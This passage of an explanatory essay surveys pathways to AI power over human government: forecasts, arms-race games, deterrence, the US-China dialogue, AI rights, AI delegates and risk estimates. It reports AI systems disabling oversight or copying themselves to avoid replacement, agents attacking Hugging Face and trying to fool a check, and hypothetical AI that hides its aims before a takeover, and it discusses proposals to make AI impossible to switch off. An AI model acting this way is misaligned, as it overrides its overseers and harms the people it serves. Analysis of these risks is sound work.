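Kokotajlo and colleagues meant the scenario as a forecast, not as advice. In February 2026 they graded their predictions for 2025 and estimated that measurable progress had been very roughly 65% as fast as in the scenario, while most of their qualitative predictions were on schedule. At that pace, the committee's vote would come in early 2029 instead of October 2027. This is a respectable record for such specific predictions, but it covers only the early part of the scenario, in which AI agents gradually improve. It provides little evidence about whether a later system would turn on its developers.

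A detailed scenario can also seem more likely than it is. If a story has ten steps and each has an 80% chance of following from the last, the whole story has about an 11% chance (0.8¹⁰). Other stories could still lead to the same endings, so the scenario is most useful for showing how one event could cause the next.

The team has since published *AI 2040: Plan A*, which describes what it thinks should happen. In this plan, the United States and China agree to ban runaway improvement of AI by AI, check each other's compliance, and delay superintelligence until 2040. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that Kokotajlo also wants AI companies to be open about everything except their model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) so that outsiders can check their work.

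### How fear of losing could put AI in charge

The committee in *AI 2027* distrusts Agent-4 and uses it anyway, because it trusts China even less. Scott Alexander, a co-author of the scenario, says in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that the arms race leads the United States and China to neglect safety and automate their economies "over public objections".

Speed could put armies under the same pressure. Suppose two hostile countries use AI to detect incoming attacks, and each requires an officer to approve any response. The officer needs five minutes, while an AI system acting alone would need a few seconds. The invented scores below show how well each country does; higher is better.

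| | Country B keeps human approval | Country B lets AI act alone |
|---|---|---|
| **Country A keeps human approval** | A: 3, B: 3 | A: 1, B: 4 |
| **Country A lets AI act alone** | A: 4, B: 1 | A: 2, B: 2 |

A scores one point more by letting AI act alone, whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both countries therefore remove their officers and score 2 each, although they would have scored 3 each if both had kept them. Fear of being the slower side is enough to lead both governments to this outcome, even if neither believes that AI should make military decisions.

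Real governments do not always behave like this. Carlsmith notes that drug companies compete fiercely without abandoning safety, partly because regulation and lawsuits make carelessness expensive. In November 2024 the American and Chinese presidents agreed that people, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. The scores would also change if military leaders thought an AI system might start a war by mistake, since letting it act alone would then endanger their own side.

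An agreement to keep human approval would need a way to detect violations. If a country gains one point by breaking the agreement and loses two if caught, cheating becomes a loss on average once the chance of detection exceeds 50%. That level of detection could be hard to achieve, because satellites can count missile silos but can't show whether an officer reads a recommendation or approves it in two seconds. A country could formally comply while its officers become as ineffective as the reviewers in a hollowed-out benefits office.

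### Deterrence by sabotage

If states cannot trust each other to hold back, they might threaten each other instead. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes a form of deterrence called mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM. A state that saw a rival trying to gain permanent dominance through AI could sabotage the rival's project, for example with cyberattacks. Neither state would try to gain such dominance because each would expect the other to respond this way. The name recalls mutual assured destruction, the nuclear stand-off in which neither side could attack without being destroyed in return.

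Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue that states already have the means and motive to sabotage each other's AI projects, and that building a stable arrangement around this fact is better than ignoring it. They say they are not calling for attacks on other countries' data centres. Their proposal has an advantage over a race because it gives states a reason to stop projects that could escape human control, as well as projects that could let one state dominate its rivals.

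*Against racing to AGI* (2025) regards deterrence as promising but points out several weaknesses. Deterrence would probably slow AI development rather than stop it, and any act of sabotage could escalate into war. It would also become more dangerous if AI projects could withstand cyberattacks, because the only remaining threat would be a missile strike.

Suppose a state would suffer 1,000 units of harm if its rival achieved dominance, and that sabotage would certainly prevent this. If a cyberattack would bring the state 100 units of harm, including the risk of retaliation, it is worth launching once the state thinks the rival has more than a 10% chance of succeeding. If the state can use only missiles, which would bring it 500 units of harm, it should wait until the chance exceeds 50%. The rival could therefore get much closer to dominance before the threat of sabotage became believable,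 and carrying it out would mean open war.

The comparison with nuclear weapons is also weaker than it looks. Nuclear deterrence relies on the threat of retaliation after an unmistakable attack, while MAIM requires a state to act before its rival has done anything visible, based on guesses about what is happening inside a data centre. A government could overestimate its rival's progress and attack a harmless project, or underestimate it and act too late. Deterrence could still give states more time, but only if each side can see enough of the other's work to avoid panicking.

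### The US-China dialogue

On 25 September 2026, after President Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, the White House announced that the United States and China would hold regular talks on the risks and benefits of AI and set up a channel for reporting incidents. The American side calls the talks the Super Intelligence Dialogue because President Trump prefers the term "super intelligence". *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the two countries would meet by November. Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* says that China's foreign ministry confirmed both the talks and the reporting channel.

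According to the Greek technology site InfoCom, the White House did not say when the channel would open, what counts as an incident, or what each side would have to reveal. In November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the United States and China had established the dialogue. *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state news agency Sputnik, reports that he hopes to exchange ways of testing advanced models before release and of "keeping human judgment firmly in command of this technology".

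The channel could prevent a war that neither side wants. If American AI agents broke into a Chinese hospital's computers during a test, China might take it for a deliberate attack. A quick call from Washington could explain what had happened, but only if Washington knew. In July, OpenAI took about a week to discover that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, so the American government could not have warned anyone during that time.

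The analyst Paul Triolo told VOA that both governments would first have to make their large AI companies report serious incidents, then agree on which ones to share. Chris McGuire, a former White House official, thought the summit's limited results might be close to the most that relations between the two countries allow, but he still expected the talks to help each side understand the risks. The agreement deals with misunderstandings, but it doesn't slow either country's AI development or include inspections, so it falls far short of Plan A.

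### Would a conflict be short?

Carlsmith briefly considers a conflict between people and an AI system that neither side wins completely, because people cannot undo the system's gains without losses they are unwilling to accept. The system might have so many backup copies that removing them would mean shutting down the internet, or it might control weapons that would make further fighting ruinous. The two sides might then reach a compromise that confines the AI to certain places or industries and leaves the rest to people.

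A contest between people and AI systems could be long because the AI systems would need physical supplies. Computer chips wear out, and a chip factory costs billions and depends on suppliers in many countries. If people still ran the chip factories, power stations and ports, an AI system that destroyed them would cut off its own supplies. People could also have capable AI systems on their side. The opposing AI systems might be divided, and people might be able to bargain with one group against another. The agents that attacked Hugging Face, for example, often got in each other's way, and some ignored requests from others to pause.

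The opposing argument is that a system able to plan well would not start a fight it might lose. It would cooperate until people were weak, so most of the conflict would be over before anyone noticed it. In the race ending of *AI 2027*, the AI spends more than two years gaining trust and building robots, and the killing then takes very little time. People would also depend on the systems they were fighting, so a government that switched off its AI might shut down its hospitals, payments and air defences too.

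This argument is persuasive for a single, far-sighted superintelligence, and less so for the systems that come before it. An earlier system might have to act early because its developers were about to replace it, or it might misjudge its position. The agents in July were skilled hackers, yet they spent days trying to fool a check that did not exist. Mistakes like that could start an open conflict while people still had a good chance of winning. A short conflict is therefore most likely if AI systems stay hidden until people depend on them for almost everything, and a long one if they act sooner.

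Even a successful truce might not last, because an AI system that had already seized some power would have reasons to seek more. Suppose a truce leaves AI systems with a share *s* as much as people have of everything that matters in a conflict, such as energy, factories and computers. If the AI side grows at a yearly rate *g* and the human side at *h*, the two become equal after

ln(1/*s*) ÷ ln((1 + *g*)/(1 + *h*)) years

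The table assumes that AI starts with a tenth of what people have and that the human side grows by 3% a year.

| Yearly growth of the AI side | Years until it equals the human side |
|---|---|
| 10% | 35 |
| 30% | 10 |
| 100% | 3.5 |

People could lengthen these times by controlling something the AI side needed to grow, such as its supply of chips. They could also give AI systems more to lose from breaking the truce, which is one argument for offering them legal rights. But a truce that depends on controlling chips would end when the AI side learned to make its own. Ten years would still be valuable if people used them to build AI systems they could trust and to take back the services they had stopped running.

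## Political orders in which AI systems are members

A truce between people and AI systems might grow into a shared political order with rules that bind both. Transformation can happen this way, but it does not require a conflict first. On this pathway, people change who belongs to the political community, or how its members decide, rather than keeping authority to themselves or giving it away. Eventually it is no longer clear whether people or AI systems rule.

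Proposals for political orders with AI members differ in how much they would change. A parliament of AI delegates would alter how citizens vote without admitting new citizens. Giving AI systems legal rights would let them act in markets and courts on their own behalf, and merging people with machines would change what a citizen is.

### A parliament of AI delegates

Large countries elect representatives partly because no citizen has time to study every bill. Under a rule of one person, one bot, each citizen would have an AI delegate to read the bills and vote. In Scott Alexander's version, the "Parliament of Angels", the delegates would also negotiate with each other. Each would try to vote as its citizen would if that citizen were cleverer, better informed and willing to spend thousands of hours on the work. Alexander points to California, where voters decide many laws directly and interest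 groups try to trick them. A delegate would read far enough to find the clause near the bottom of his imagined "End Homelessness Act" that gives one cent to ending homelessness and $10 billion to the act's sponsors.

The delegate would first need to learn its citizen's views. Ana, the voter who prefers higher Child Benefit to nurseries and nurseries to tax cuts, might answer a questionnaire, write an essay, or name a commentator she mostly agrees with and list the exceptions. The delegate would then predict her opinion on questions she had never considered.

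Language models can already do this moderately well. For *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (2024), Joon Sung Park and colleagues interviewed 1,052 Americans for about two hours each, then had a language model use each transcript to answer a standard social survey as that person would. The model matched about 69% of their answers. Participants who retook the survey two weeks later matched about 81% of their own answers, so the model was about 85% as accurate as they were. Models given only a person's age, gender, race and political leaning did worse. In a study of Brazil's 2022 presidential election, Jairo Gudiño, Umberto Grandi and César Hidalgo (2024) found that language models predicted people's choices between policies better than assuming that everyone agrees with their candidate.

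These experiments tested whether a model could predict what people think now. Alexander wants delegates to vote as people would if they knew more, which is much harder to test. If Ana's delegate voted against a benefit increase that she supported, the vote might reflect a drawback she had missed, or it might be a mistake. Her objection could not show which, because she might drop it if she knew more.

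Random mistakes by delegates would be less dangerous than mistakes in one direction. If 60% of citizens support a bill and each delegate has an 85% chance of voting as its citizen would, about 57% of the votes will be in favour (0.6 × 0.85 + 0.4 × 0.15), and the bill still passes. But if 55% support a bill and delegates misread one supporter in ten as an opponent, while never making the opposite mistake, only 49.5% of the votes will be in favour, and the bill fails. A supplier with many customers could cause such an error deliberately or by accident, and no individual citizen would see anything unusual.

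### Bargaining and overruling

After learning Ana's views, her delegate would bargain for her. Ana and Ben both prefer nurseries to tax cuts, so their delegates could agree to fund nurseries. Cara's delegate could then offer Ana's delegate a deal on higher Child Benefit, which Ana and Cara both prefer to nurseries. Ben's delegate could break up that deal by offering Cara's delegate a tax cut. Ana's and Ben's delegates would then return to nurseries, and the cycle could start again. Negotiating faster would not end it. The parliament would need a rule for when bargaining stops, and whoever wrote that rule could influence which policy won.

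Alexander's proposal leaves citizens in charge because Ana could overrule her delegate and vote herself. But the right to overrule conflicts with the power to bargain. If Ana's delegate promises to support Ben's nurseries this month in return for his support on Child Benefit next month, Ben's delegate can rely on the promise only if Ana will not change her mind in between. One compromise would publish each deal, give citizens a week to withdraw, and make it binding after that. Ana would then have to read the deals, which would take her 25 hours a year if there were 300 votes and each took five minutes. Many citizens would probably stop checking, as busy officials do.

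Some people have hoped that AI systems could trust each other's promises by inspecting each other's code. A commenter on *three thoughts on civilisational handoff* doubts this, because developers now grow AI systems through training instead of writing them line by line, and the systems cannot interpret their own weights. A separate comment on the post warns that keeping human institutions is probably not enough to let people take power back, because the institutions may weaken from lack of use, as civic skills might under an AI government.

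A reply to *LLMs may enable direct democracy at scale* objects to direct democracy itself. It argues that many of America's great achievements in government went against public opinion, and that leaders need room to weigh competing demands and make deals in private. Delegates could also make private deals, but then citizens would not know what their delegates had given away.

AI could also play a smaller part in voting. *Democracy in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (Pournaras, Majumdar and colleagues, 2026), the introduction to a handbook, describes work on *liquid democracy*, in which citizens can vote directly or lend their vote to someone they trust. AI could suggest a person with similar views. The vote would go to a human who could explain it, although few people would have a representative who agreed with them as closely as a good delegate might.

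### Why AI systems might keep a bargain

AI delegates would still belong to citizens, whereas *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026), by a law professor and a philosopher, proposes giving AI systems rights of their own. The main reason is human safety, so the argument does not depend on whether AI systems are conscious. The proposal concerns systems that can plan strategically, have at least moderate power, and have goals that partly conflict with human goals.

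Under present law, an AI system is its developer's property. If the system's goals overlapped with the developer's by 40% and a replacement's would overlap by 80%, the developer would want to replace it. The system would have a reason to resist, as in Carlsmith's argument, and resistance would give people more reason to act quickly. In tests that Salib and Goldstein cite, models that learned they would be replaced by systems with different goals tried to disable their oversight or copy themselves to other computers. The tests were artificial, but the models behaved as the argument predicts.

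Salib and Goldstein model the conflict as a game between humanity and one AI system. Each side can ignore the other or attack, which means trying to destroy or permanently disempower it. Salib and Goldstein conclude that this is a prisoner's dilemma, like the one facing the hostile countries deciding whether to let AI control their weapons. The table ranks the outcomes of such a game for each side, from 4 (best) to 1 (worst).

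| | AI ignores people | AI attacks |
|---|---|---|
| **People ignore AI** | People: 3, AI: 3 | People: 1, AI: 4 |
| **People attack** | People: 4, AI: 1 | People: 2, AI: 2 |

People and the AI each do better by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack even though both would prefer peace. Threatening to punish the AI would add little, because it already expects people to switch it off. Promising the AI a right not to be switched off would not work reliably either, because people could not convincingly commit to respecting that right as AI became more capable, and the right would benefit the AI only by making people worse off.

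Trade benefits both sides, so Salib and Goldstein want AI systems to be able to make contracts, own property and sue for damages, as companies already can. People might, for example, give an AI system computing power in return for a cancer cure. A contract not to destroy each other would be worthless, since nobody would be left to sue if one side broke it. But courts could enforce billions of small deals, and the prospect of future deals would give both sides a reason to stay at peace.

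How much trade would be enough? Treat the scores in the table as amounts, and suppose that trade is worth *t* to each side in the first year. Let *d* be the value each side puts on a year's trade compared with the year before. Peace is then worth 3 + *t*/(1 − *d*), and it beats a successful surprise attack, worth 4, if

*t*/(1 − *d*) > 1

If *t* is 0.2 and *d* is 0.9, trade adds 2 and peace is worth 5. If *d* is only 0.7, trade adds about 0.67, peace is worth 3.67, and attacking is better again. An AI system that expects its developer to replace it next year would have a low *d* because it could not benefit from later trade, so contract rights would do little for it.

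Even with enough trade, peace is not certain. A side that expects an attack still gets 2 by attacking but only 1 by waiting, so each side has to believe that the other wants peace. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) finds a similar condition in a game where people choose whether to trust an AI system or shut it down first. If the system has no net reason to prefer cooperation to fighting, no peaceful outcome is stable, because people will see the danger and shut it down. People could also shut down a peaceful system if they misjudged its motives.

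The historical evidence for the argument is mixed. Salib and Goldstein suggest that trade may explain why economically connected countries fight less often. But Britain and Germany were major trading partners when they went to war in 1914, and the United States broke many treaties with Native American nations as settlers became strong enough to take their land. Trade encourages peace most when neither side can seize what it wants, and that condition would not hold between people and a superintelligence.

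### The displacement objection

The argument also requires people to have something to sell. Salib and Goldstein expect people to stay better than AI at some valuable tasks for a while. After that, people could still have a *comparative advantage* in some tasks, meaning that they would give up less by doing those tasks than an AI system would.

Suppose that in an hour an AI system can write 100 reports worth £10 each or conduct 20 interviews, while a person can conduct two interviews. In the time the AI takes to conduct one interview, it could write five reports worth £50 in total. It would therefore gain by paying a person anything less than £50 per interview, so the person could earn up to £100 an hour despite being ten times slower. But the person could earn this much only while AI time is scarce. If anyone could run another copy of the AI for £1 an hour, an interview would cost 5p and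 the person could earn only 10p an hour.

Property rights might make this happen sooner. An AI system does not need food or a pension, so it could spend almost everything it earned on computing power to run more copies of itself. It might outbid people for land and energy, as in the more extreme version of gradual disempowerment, and it would have a legal claim to what it bought. Wealth can also bring political influence without a vote, as it does for companies, which can lobby and fund campaigns in many countries.

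Salib and Goldstein regard these rights as a foundation for legal duties, not a complete solution. An AI system that owned property would at least have something to lose if a court fined it. A government could also tax AI-owned wealth and share the revenue, although its citizens would then be living on money from AI. Their case is strongest while AI systems can do serious damage but still need human workers, and the objection matters more the longer AI systems keep improving after that.

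Timing is also difficult because nobody may know whether an AI system deserves rights for its own sake. According to *The Full Rights Dilemma for A.I. Systems of Debatable Personhood* (2023), if people refuse full rights to systems that turn out to be persons, they will have treated persons as disposable property. If they grant full rights to systems that are not persons, they may sacrifice human interests for nothing, and even a safety test might violate those rights. *Defining and Explorting the Intelligence Space* (2023) raises a similar concern that a focus on alignment could turn AI systems into slaves, and suggests making them "responsible members of society" instead. Contract and property rights fall well short of full equality, so they might be a reasonable compromise while the question remains open.

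### Would rights rule out an off-switch?

*Against Coercion* (2026) goes further than Salib and Goldstein. It argues that a superintelligence would seek control mainly because people could turn it off, so it should own its weights and the computing power it needs to exist. Under this proposal, nobody could take these away, just as nobody could take away a person's right to bodily integrity. The paper expects AI systems to value a contract that protected this ownership, partly because it would protect them from each other.

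*AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) argues that giving AI systems rights would not prevent people from shutting down a dangerous one. Human rights law already balances rights against each other and requires fair procedures before a government restricts a right. Courts could treat AI systems the same way. The paper considers this at least as safe as leaving AI systems without rights.

The two proposals would conflict in an emergency. The attack on Hugging Face lasted three days, far less time than an ordinary court case takes. A workable law could let officials suspend a system immediately and hold a hearing afterwards, as police can arrest a suspect before trial. Suspension harms a system less than arrest harms a person, since engineers can save the system and restart it if the court finds no danger. But the rule would work only if people could find every copy of the system.

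### What the law says now

As far as public records show, no country has made an AI system a legal person. Saudi Arabia announced in 2017 that it had given citizenship to a robot, Sophia, but this was mainly publicity, like Albania's appointment of an AI minister. The European Parliament suggested the same year that the most sophisticated robots might eventually become "electronic persons", but in 2020 it said that AI systems did not need legal personality.

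Several American states have forbidden legal personhood for AI. Idaho did so in 2022, in a law that also denies it to animals and the environment. North Dakota excluded AI from its legal definition of a person in 2023, and in 2024 Utah barred its government bodies from recognising AI as a person.

These bans may not keep AI systems from doing business. A 2021 Wyoming law allowed software to manage some companies. The legal scholar Shawn Bayern has argued that an AI system could control an ordinary American company with no human owners if people set the company up in the right way and then left. Other lawyers dispute this, and courts have not settled it. If Bayern is right, an AI system could gain most of the rights that Salib and Goldstein propose without any legislature deciding to grant them.

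### Merging people and machines

Some technologists hope that people will become part of AI and so will not have to defend themselves against it. In *The Merge* (2017), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, argued that two species that both want to dominate the planet will come into conflict, and that merging with AI is probably the best outcome for people. He thought this might involve electrodes in the brain or just a close friendship with a chatbot. Elon Musk, who co-founded the brain-implant company Neuralink, has warned that people who do not merge could end up like AI's house cats. He expects that a fast enough connection to the brain would make AI an extension of each person's will.

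Current implants are very far from creating a merged mind. Neuralink had reported about 20 recipients by early 2026, mostly people with paralysis who use the device to control a computer. In a 2024 study, Nicholas Card and colleagues implanted 256 electrodes in a man who could no longer speak clearly because of motor neurone disease. The system turned his attempts to speak into text at about 32 words a minute, with up to 97.5% of the words correct. This greatly improved his life, but ordinary conversation is about five times as fast. These devices mostly read signals about movement, but a merged mind would also need to receive complex ideas.

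Better electrodes may not solve the problem. Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister (2024) estimate in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* that people think and act at only about ten bits of information a second, although their senses take in vastly more. If the brain is that slow, a faster connection would give a minister more information without helping her decide more quickly. The AI part of the merged mind would make most of the decisions, and it would be hard to say how much of the minister's own judgement remained.

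Merging would also leave open who controls the machine part. Second Sight, an American company, gave more than 350 blind people partial vision with retinal implants, then stopped supporting the devices when it ran into financial trouble. Some recipients later lost their artificial sight and could not get repairs. If a company had similar control over part of a voter's memory or judgement, it could influence her vote without persuading her of anything. Chile amended its constitution in 2021 to protect brain activity and the information drawn from it, and in 2023 its Supreme Court ordered a company to delete a former senator's brain data. This protects privacy but does not guarantee anyone a working implant.

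### One ruler, a few or many

In the *Politics*, Aristotle classified governments by how many people rule and whether they rule for the common good or their own benefit. *Governance Forms in the Age of Superintelligence* (Inoue, 2026) applies this classification to three possible futures. In a singleton, one AI system or the organisation controlling it dominates everyone else. In a multipolar future, several states or companies compete using their own advanced systems. In an ecosystem, many different AI systems, people and organisations depend on each other.

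| Future | Number of rulers | If they rule for the common good | If they rule for themselves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singleton | One | Monarchy | Tyranny |
| Multipolar | A few | Aristocracy | Oligarchy |
| Ecosystem | Many | Polity | Mob rule |

Inoue expects competition to make oligarchy much more likely than aristocracy in a multipolar future. Inoue prefers the ecosystem, because AI systems that need the network to achieve their goals would have a reason to keep it stable. But these systems might need each other without needing people. An ecosystem of this kind could be very stable and still neglect human interests, much as a healthy economy can neglect people who have nothing to sell. In that case, it would be an oligarchy from a human point of view, even though it would be a polity for its AI members.

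The classification also puts a human dictator with a powerful AI system in the same category as an AI system that rules alone, so it is a poor guide to whether people are still in charge. But it draws attention to who benefits, which matters more on this pathway.

Aristotle defined a citizen as someone who takes part in judging and holding office. By that standard, AI systems with only contract and property rights would not be citizens. They would be more like the *metics* of ancient Athens, resident foreigners who traded and paid taxes but could not vote and usually could not own land. Athens kept this division for generations, so economic rights do not have to lead to political ones. But the division might be harder to keep with AI systems, because they could multiply much faster than metics and come to do most of a society's work.

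### One person, one vote

Giving AI systems their own votes would threaten the rule of one person, one vote. A reader of Forethought's newsletter objected that powerful people could create huge numbers of digital minds to vote for them, and so take over every institution. AI delegates do not threaten the one-vote rule, because each vote belongs to a citizen no matter how many copies of the delegate exist.

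Cost might not stop people from running large numbers of AI systems for their votes. If one AI voter cost $100 a year to run, 50 million of them, as many voters as a medium-sized country has, would cost $5 billion. That is less than a third of the $15.9 billion that the research group OpenSecrets estimated for spending on the 2024 US federal elections.

A country could give one vote to each model and make all its copies share it. But a developer could retrain every copy slightly and claim that each was a different individual. Officials would then have to decide how different two systems must be to get separate votes, a question that has never come up with human voters. Requiring AI voters to wait 18 years, as human children do, would slow the growth of the AI electorate but not limit its eventual size.

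A fixed share of the votes would prevent AI systems from outvoting people, however many copies existed, but it could still give them a great deal of power if they voted together. With 20% of all votes, a united AI bloc could win whenever more than 37.5% of human voters agreed with it (30 ÷ 80). Human parties would compete for its support, and one might offer it a larger share. The limit would be much more secure if changing it required a majority of human voters alone, but this would make AI systems permanently unequal members. That would be hard to defend for anyone who had admitted them in the belief that they deserved equal rights.

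No voting rule proposed so far gives AI systems equal votes while also preventing anyone from gaining votes by copying them. Until someone finds one, a country could more safely give AI systems economic rights than the vote.

### People who decline

Citizens who refused an AI delegate would keep their legal right to vote but could lose most of their influence. Suppose 10% of citizens refuse and have time to vote on only one question in ten, while everyone else's delegate votes on everything. The refusers would then cast about 1% of the votes. They would also miss the negotiations over what the bills contain. Letting them lend their votes to human representatives would restore much of their influence, especially if those representatives could bargain on equal terms.

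Delegates create a privacy problem even for people who like them. A secret ballot protects voters because nobody can check how they voted, but a delegate would hold a detailed record of its citizen's opinions, which an employer might demand to see. A law could forbid such demands, but letting citizens change their delegate's instructions in secret would be safer, because showing the instructions to someone would then prove nothing.

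Refusing an implant could be harder. If merged workers became much more productive, people without implants might be unable to find work, even though nobody had forced them to get one. Wisconsin has banned compulsory microchip implants since 2006, and a similar law could stop employers and public services from requiring a brain implant, but not from preferring people who had one. People who declined would need an income that did not depend on competing with merged workers, and an equal vote while they were still numerous enough to defend both.

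## Why analysts give the pathways different odds

No country has yet run its government with advanced AI, so nobody can calculate the odds of the five pathways from past cases. Analysts instead write scenarios, which describe how a future could come about, or publish probabilities based on their own judgement.

### How analysts build scenarios

*The future of AI* (2025), from the European think tank Centre for Future Generations, describes five futures, each with two possible endings. The futures differ mainly in how fast AI improves and whether one developer dominates or several compete. In "Plateau", progress stalls, and the world gets either cheap, useful tools or a wave of automated hacking. In one ending of "Big AI", a handful of companies become too powerful for governments to challenge.

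To build the set, the Centre for Future Generations listed 25 factors that could change important decisions about AI and kept nine that seemed mostly independent. It turned each into a yes-or-no question, such as whether AI agents could make AI research at least three times faster. Nine such questions have 2⁹, or 512, possible combinations of answers. The team discarded combinations it found inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant. For instance, it ruled out a US-China arms race without automated AI research, which alone removes 128 combinations. It then grouped the rest into about ten stories and revised them with outside experts.

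None of the nine questions is about whether voters, parliaments or courts keep their influence. The team considered job losses but treated them as a result of other factors. It also considered whether half of Americans might come to see AI as conscious, but thought this would mostly affect the chances of a treaty. These two factors matter a great deal for hollowing and transformation, so the nine questions are more useful for thinking about conflict than about either of those pathways.

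Cass-Beggs and da Mota, in *AI National Security Scenarios* (2026), describe a workshop in Ottawa in March 2025. The Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank, ran it with the Privy Council Office, which supports Canada's prime minister and cabinet. About 30 security officials, researchers and industry representatives took part. The organisers combined five speeds of AI progress, two levels of human control and three numbers of leading developers, which gives 30 possible scenarios, and chose five:

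- AI stalls at about its current level.
- AI keeps improving but falls short of human ability in a few important areas.
- Several companies or states each control a superintelligence.
- One company or state controls the only superintelligence.
- A superintelligence escapes human control.

Cass-Beggs and da Mota deliberately favoured extreme scenarios because governments tend to neglect them, so the fact that three of their five scenarios involve superintelligence by 2030 does not mean it has a 60% chance of arriving by then. They included controllable superintelligence, which they consider "highly unlikely" on short timelines, because some companies and policymakers are counting on it. They mention a 5% chance of human-level AI or superintelligence within five years only to argue that even a chance that small would justify planning.

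The results of such exercises also depend on who takes part. Participants who discussed a superintelligence under Chinese control found no benefits in it, and some called it "the worst thing that could possibly happen". Several were less worried about American control because they saw the United States as Canada's ally. Participants in Brazil or Indonesia might have listed different dangers.

Agreement between scenario sets is weaker evidence than it appears, because the same people often contribute to several of them. The Centre for Future Generations consulted Cass-Beggs and da Mota, two *AI 2027* authors, and Tom Davidson, who co-wrote *AI-Enabled Coups*.

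### Plausible is not the same as probable

A scenario is plausible if each event could reasonably lead to the next. Its probability also depends on how many other things could happen instead. The Centre for Future Generations considered giving its scenarios probabilities and decided not to. It also left out the possibility that powerful AI models are freely available and nobody misuses them on a large scale, "not because it is unlikely" but because misuse is more useful to plan for. *Foresight on AI* (2026), from the Canadian government's foresight agency, Policy Horizons Canada, likewise offers its four scenarios "not as predictions, but as tools".

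As with *AI 2027*, each added detail lowers a story's probability. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman showed at a conference in 1982 that even professional forecasters can miss this. They asked one group how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to suspend diplomatic relations the following year, and another how likely a Soviet invasion of Poland was, followed by the same suspension. The second group gave a higher probability, even though its scenario included everything in the first. Likewise, a war between the United States and China over AI must be at least as likely as the "Hot War" ending in the European set, in which an invasion of Taiwan also disrupts the supply of chips.

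### What the published estimates measure

David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, gives the highest estimate. He co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment* and used to lead a team at Anthropic that tested AI systems for alignment. In August 2025 he told the podcast host Rob Wiblin that he saw a 70% to 80% chance that almost everything he values will have been destroyed by 2100. This estimate covers every route to that outcome, including failed alignment, and also counts a world in which more competitive beings replace humanity.

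Duvenaud's estimate would fall to between 5% and 10% if he regarded a world of flourishing, competing AI systems as a good outcome. That lower figure is the chance that one stable power dominates the world and gets its values mostly wrong. It is the closest figure here to the probability of a permanent seizure of power, though it covers both human and AI rulers.

Carlsmith's estimate covers only catastrophe caused by AI systems that seek power. He gave his six steps probabilities of 65%, 80%, 40%, 65%, 40% and 95%, each assuming the earlier steps had happened. Their product is about 5%. In *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* (2021), he called this figure "highly-unstable" and subjective.

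Splitting a risk into steps can make it look too small, as Eli Lifland, a forecaster and co-author of *AI 2027*, argues in *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*. Carlsmith starts with a catastrophe and asks what would have to go wrong, while Lifland would start with a permanently safe world and ask what would have to go right. If lasting safety requires five achievements, each with a 90% chance, the chance of all five is 59% (0.9⁵), which leaves a 41% chance of falling short. The arithmetic is sound in both methods, so the choice between them depends on whether safety is the normal result or a difficult one to achieve.

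The Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 people in 2022 for its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Some were experts on particular dangers, and others were "superforecasters", people with an excellent record on short-term questions. After months of argument, the two groups still disagreed widely about AI. The blog post *The Extinction Tournament* quotes the superforecaster Peter McCluskey, who noticed no one with substantial expertise in machine learning but met only a small fraction of the participants.

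Two other estimates are widely cited. The philosopher Toby Ord put the risk of existential catastrophe from unaligned AI at 10% in *The Precipice* (2020). Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), and the median answer was a 5% chance that AI would lead to human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of power.

| Who and when | Event | Deadline | What the figure assumes or includes | Estimate |
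|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duvenaud, 2025 | Almost everything he values is destroyed | 2100 | All routes; includes replacement by more competitive beings | 70–80% |
| Duvenaud, 2025 | One stable power dominates, with mostly wrong values | 2100 | The ruler may be human or AI | 5–10% |
| Carlsmith, 2021 | Existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI | 2070 | All six steps happen | About 5% |
| Carlsmith, 2022 | Same event | 2070 | Same six steps | Over 10% |
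| Superforecasters, 2022 | AI causes the death of over 10% of people within five years | 2100 | Survivors may still govern themselves | 2.13% |
| AI risk experts, 2022 | Same event | 2100 | Same definition | 12% |
| Ord, 2020 | Existential catastrophe from unaligned AI | 2120 | Takes into account humanity's likely efforts to prevent it | 10% |
| AI researchers, surveyed 2023 | Extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | None stated | Any cause involving AI | 5% |

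The table has no separate figure for AI-enabled coups, hollowing, abdication or transformation, or for AI remaining a tool. This does not mean that any of them is unlikely. The historical rate of coups is a poor guide to the chance of an AI-enabled one, because past plotters depended on human soldiers and officials. Several of these outcomes are also hard to define precisely enough to forecast. For example, forecasters would have to agree on whether a parliament has abdicated if it could legally take its power back but no longer has the staff to do so.

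### Why nobody can add or rank the figures

Duvenaud's estimate of 70% to 80% includes AI takeover, so it does not show that hollowing is more likely than takeover. Adding Carlsmith's estimate to it would count the same catastrophes twice. The tournament's figures measure deaths, so they would leave out a handover that permanently ended human government without killing anyone.

The estimates also have different deadlines. Carlsmith's original 5% covers 2021 to 2070. If the yearly risk were constant, extending the period to 2100 would raise the total to about 8%. But he had no reason to expect a constant risk, since the danger would probably be greatest around the time people first built such systems.

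The pathways can also follow one another, which affects their odds. Duvenaud thinks the most likely future is that people gradually lose some influence, and then either alignment fails or something takes over much faster. For example, suppose 100 similar countries adopt advanced AI and 40 become hollowed out. Because judges, journalists and officials have little practical power left in those 40, one in five later suffers a coup, compared with one in 20 of the others.

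| | Countries | Later coups |
|---|---|---|
| Hollowed out | 40 | 8 |
| Not hollowed out | 60 | 3 |
| Total | 100 | 11 |

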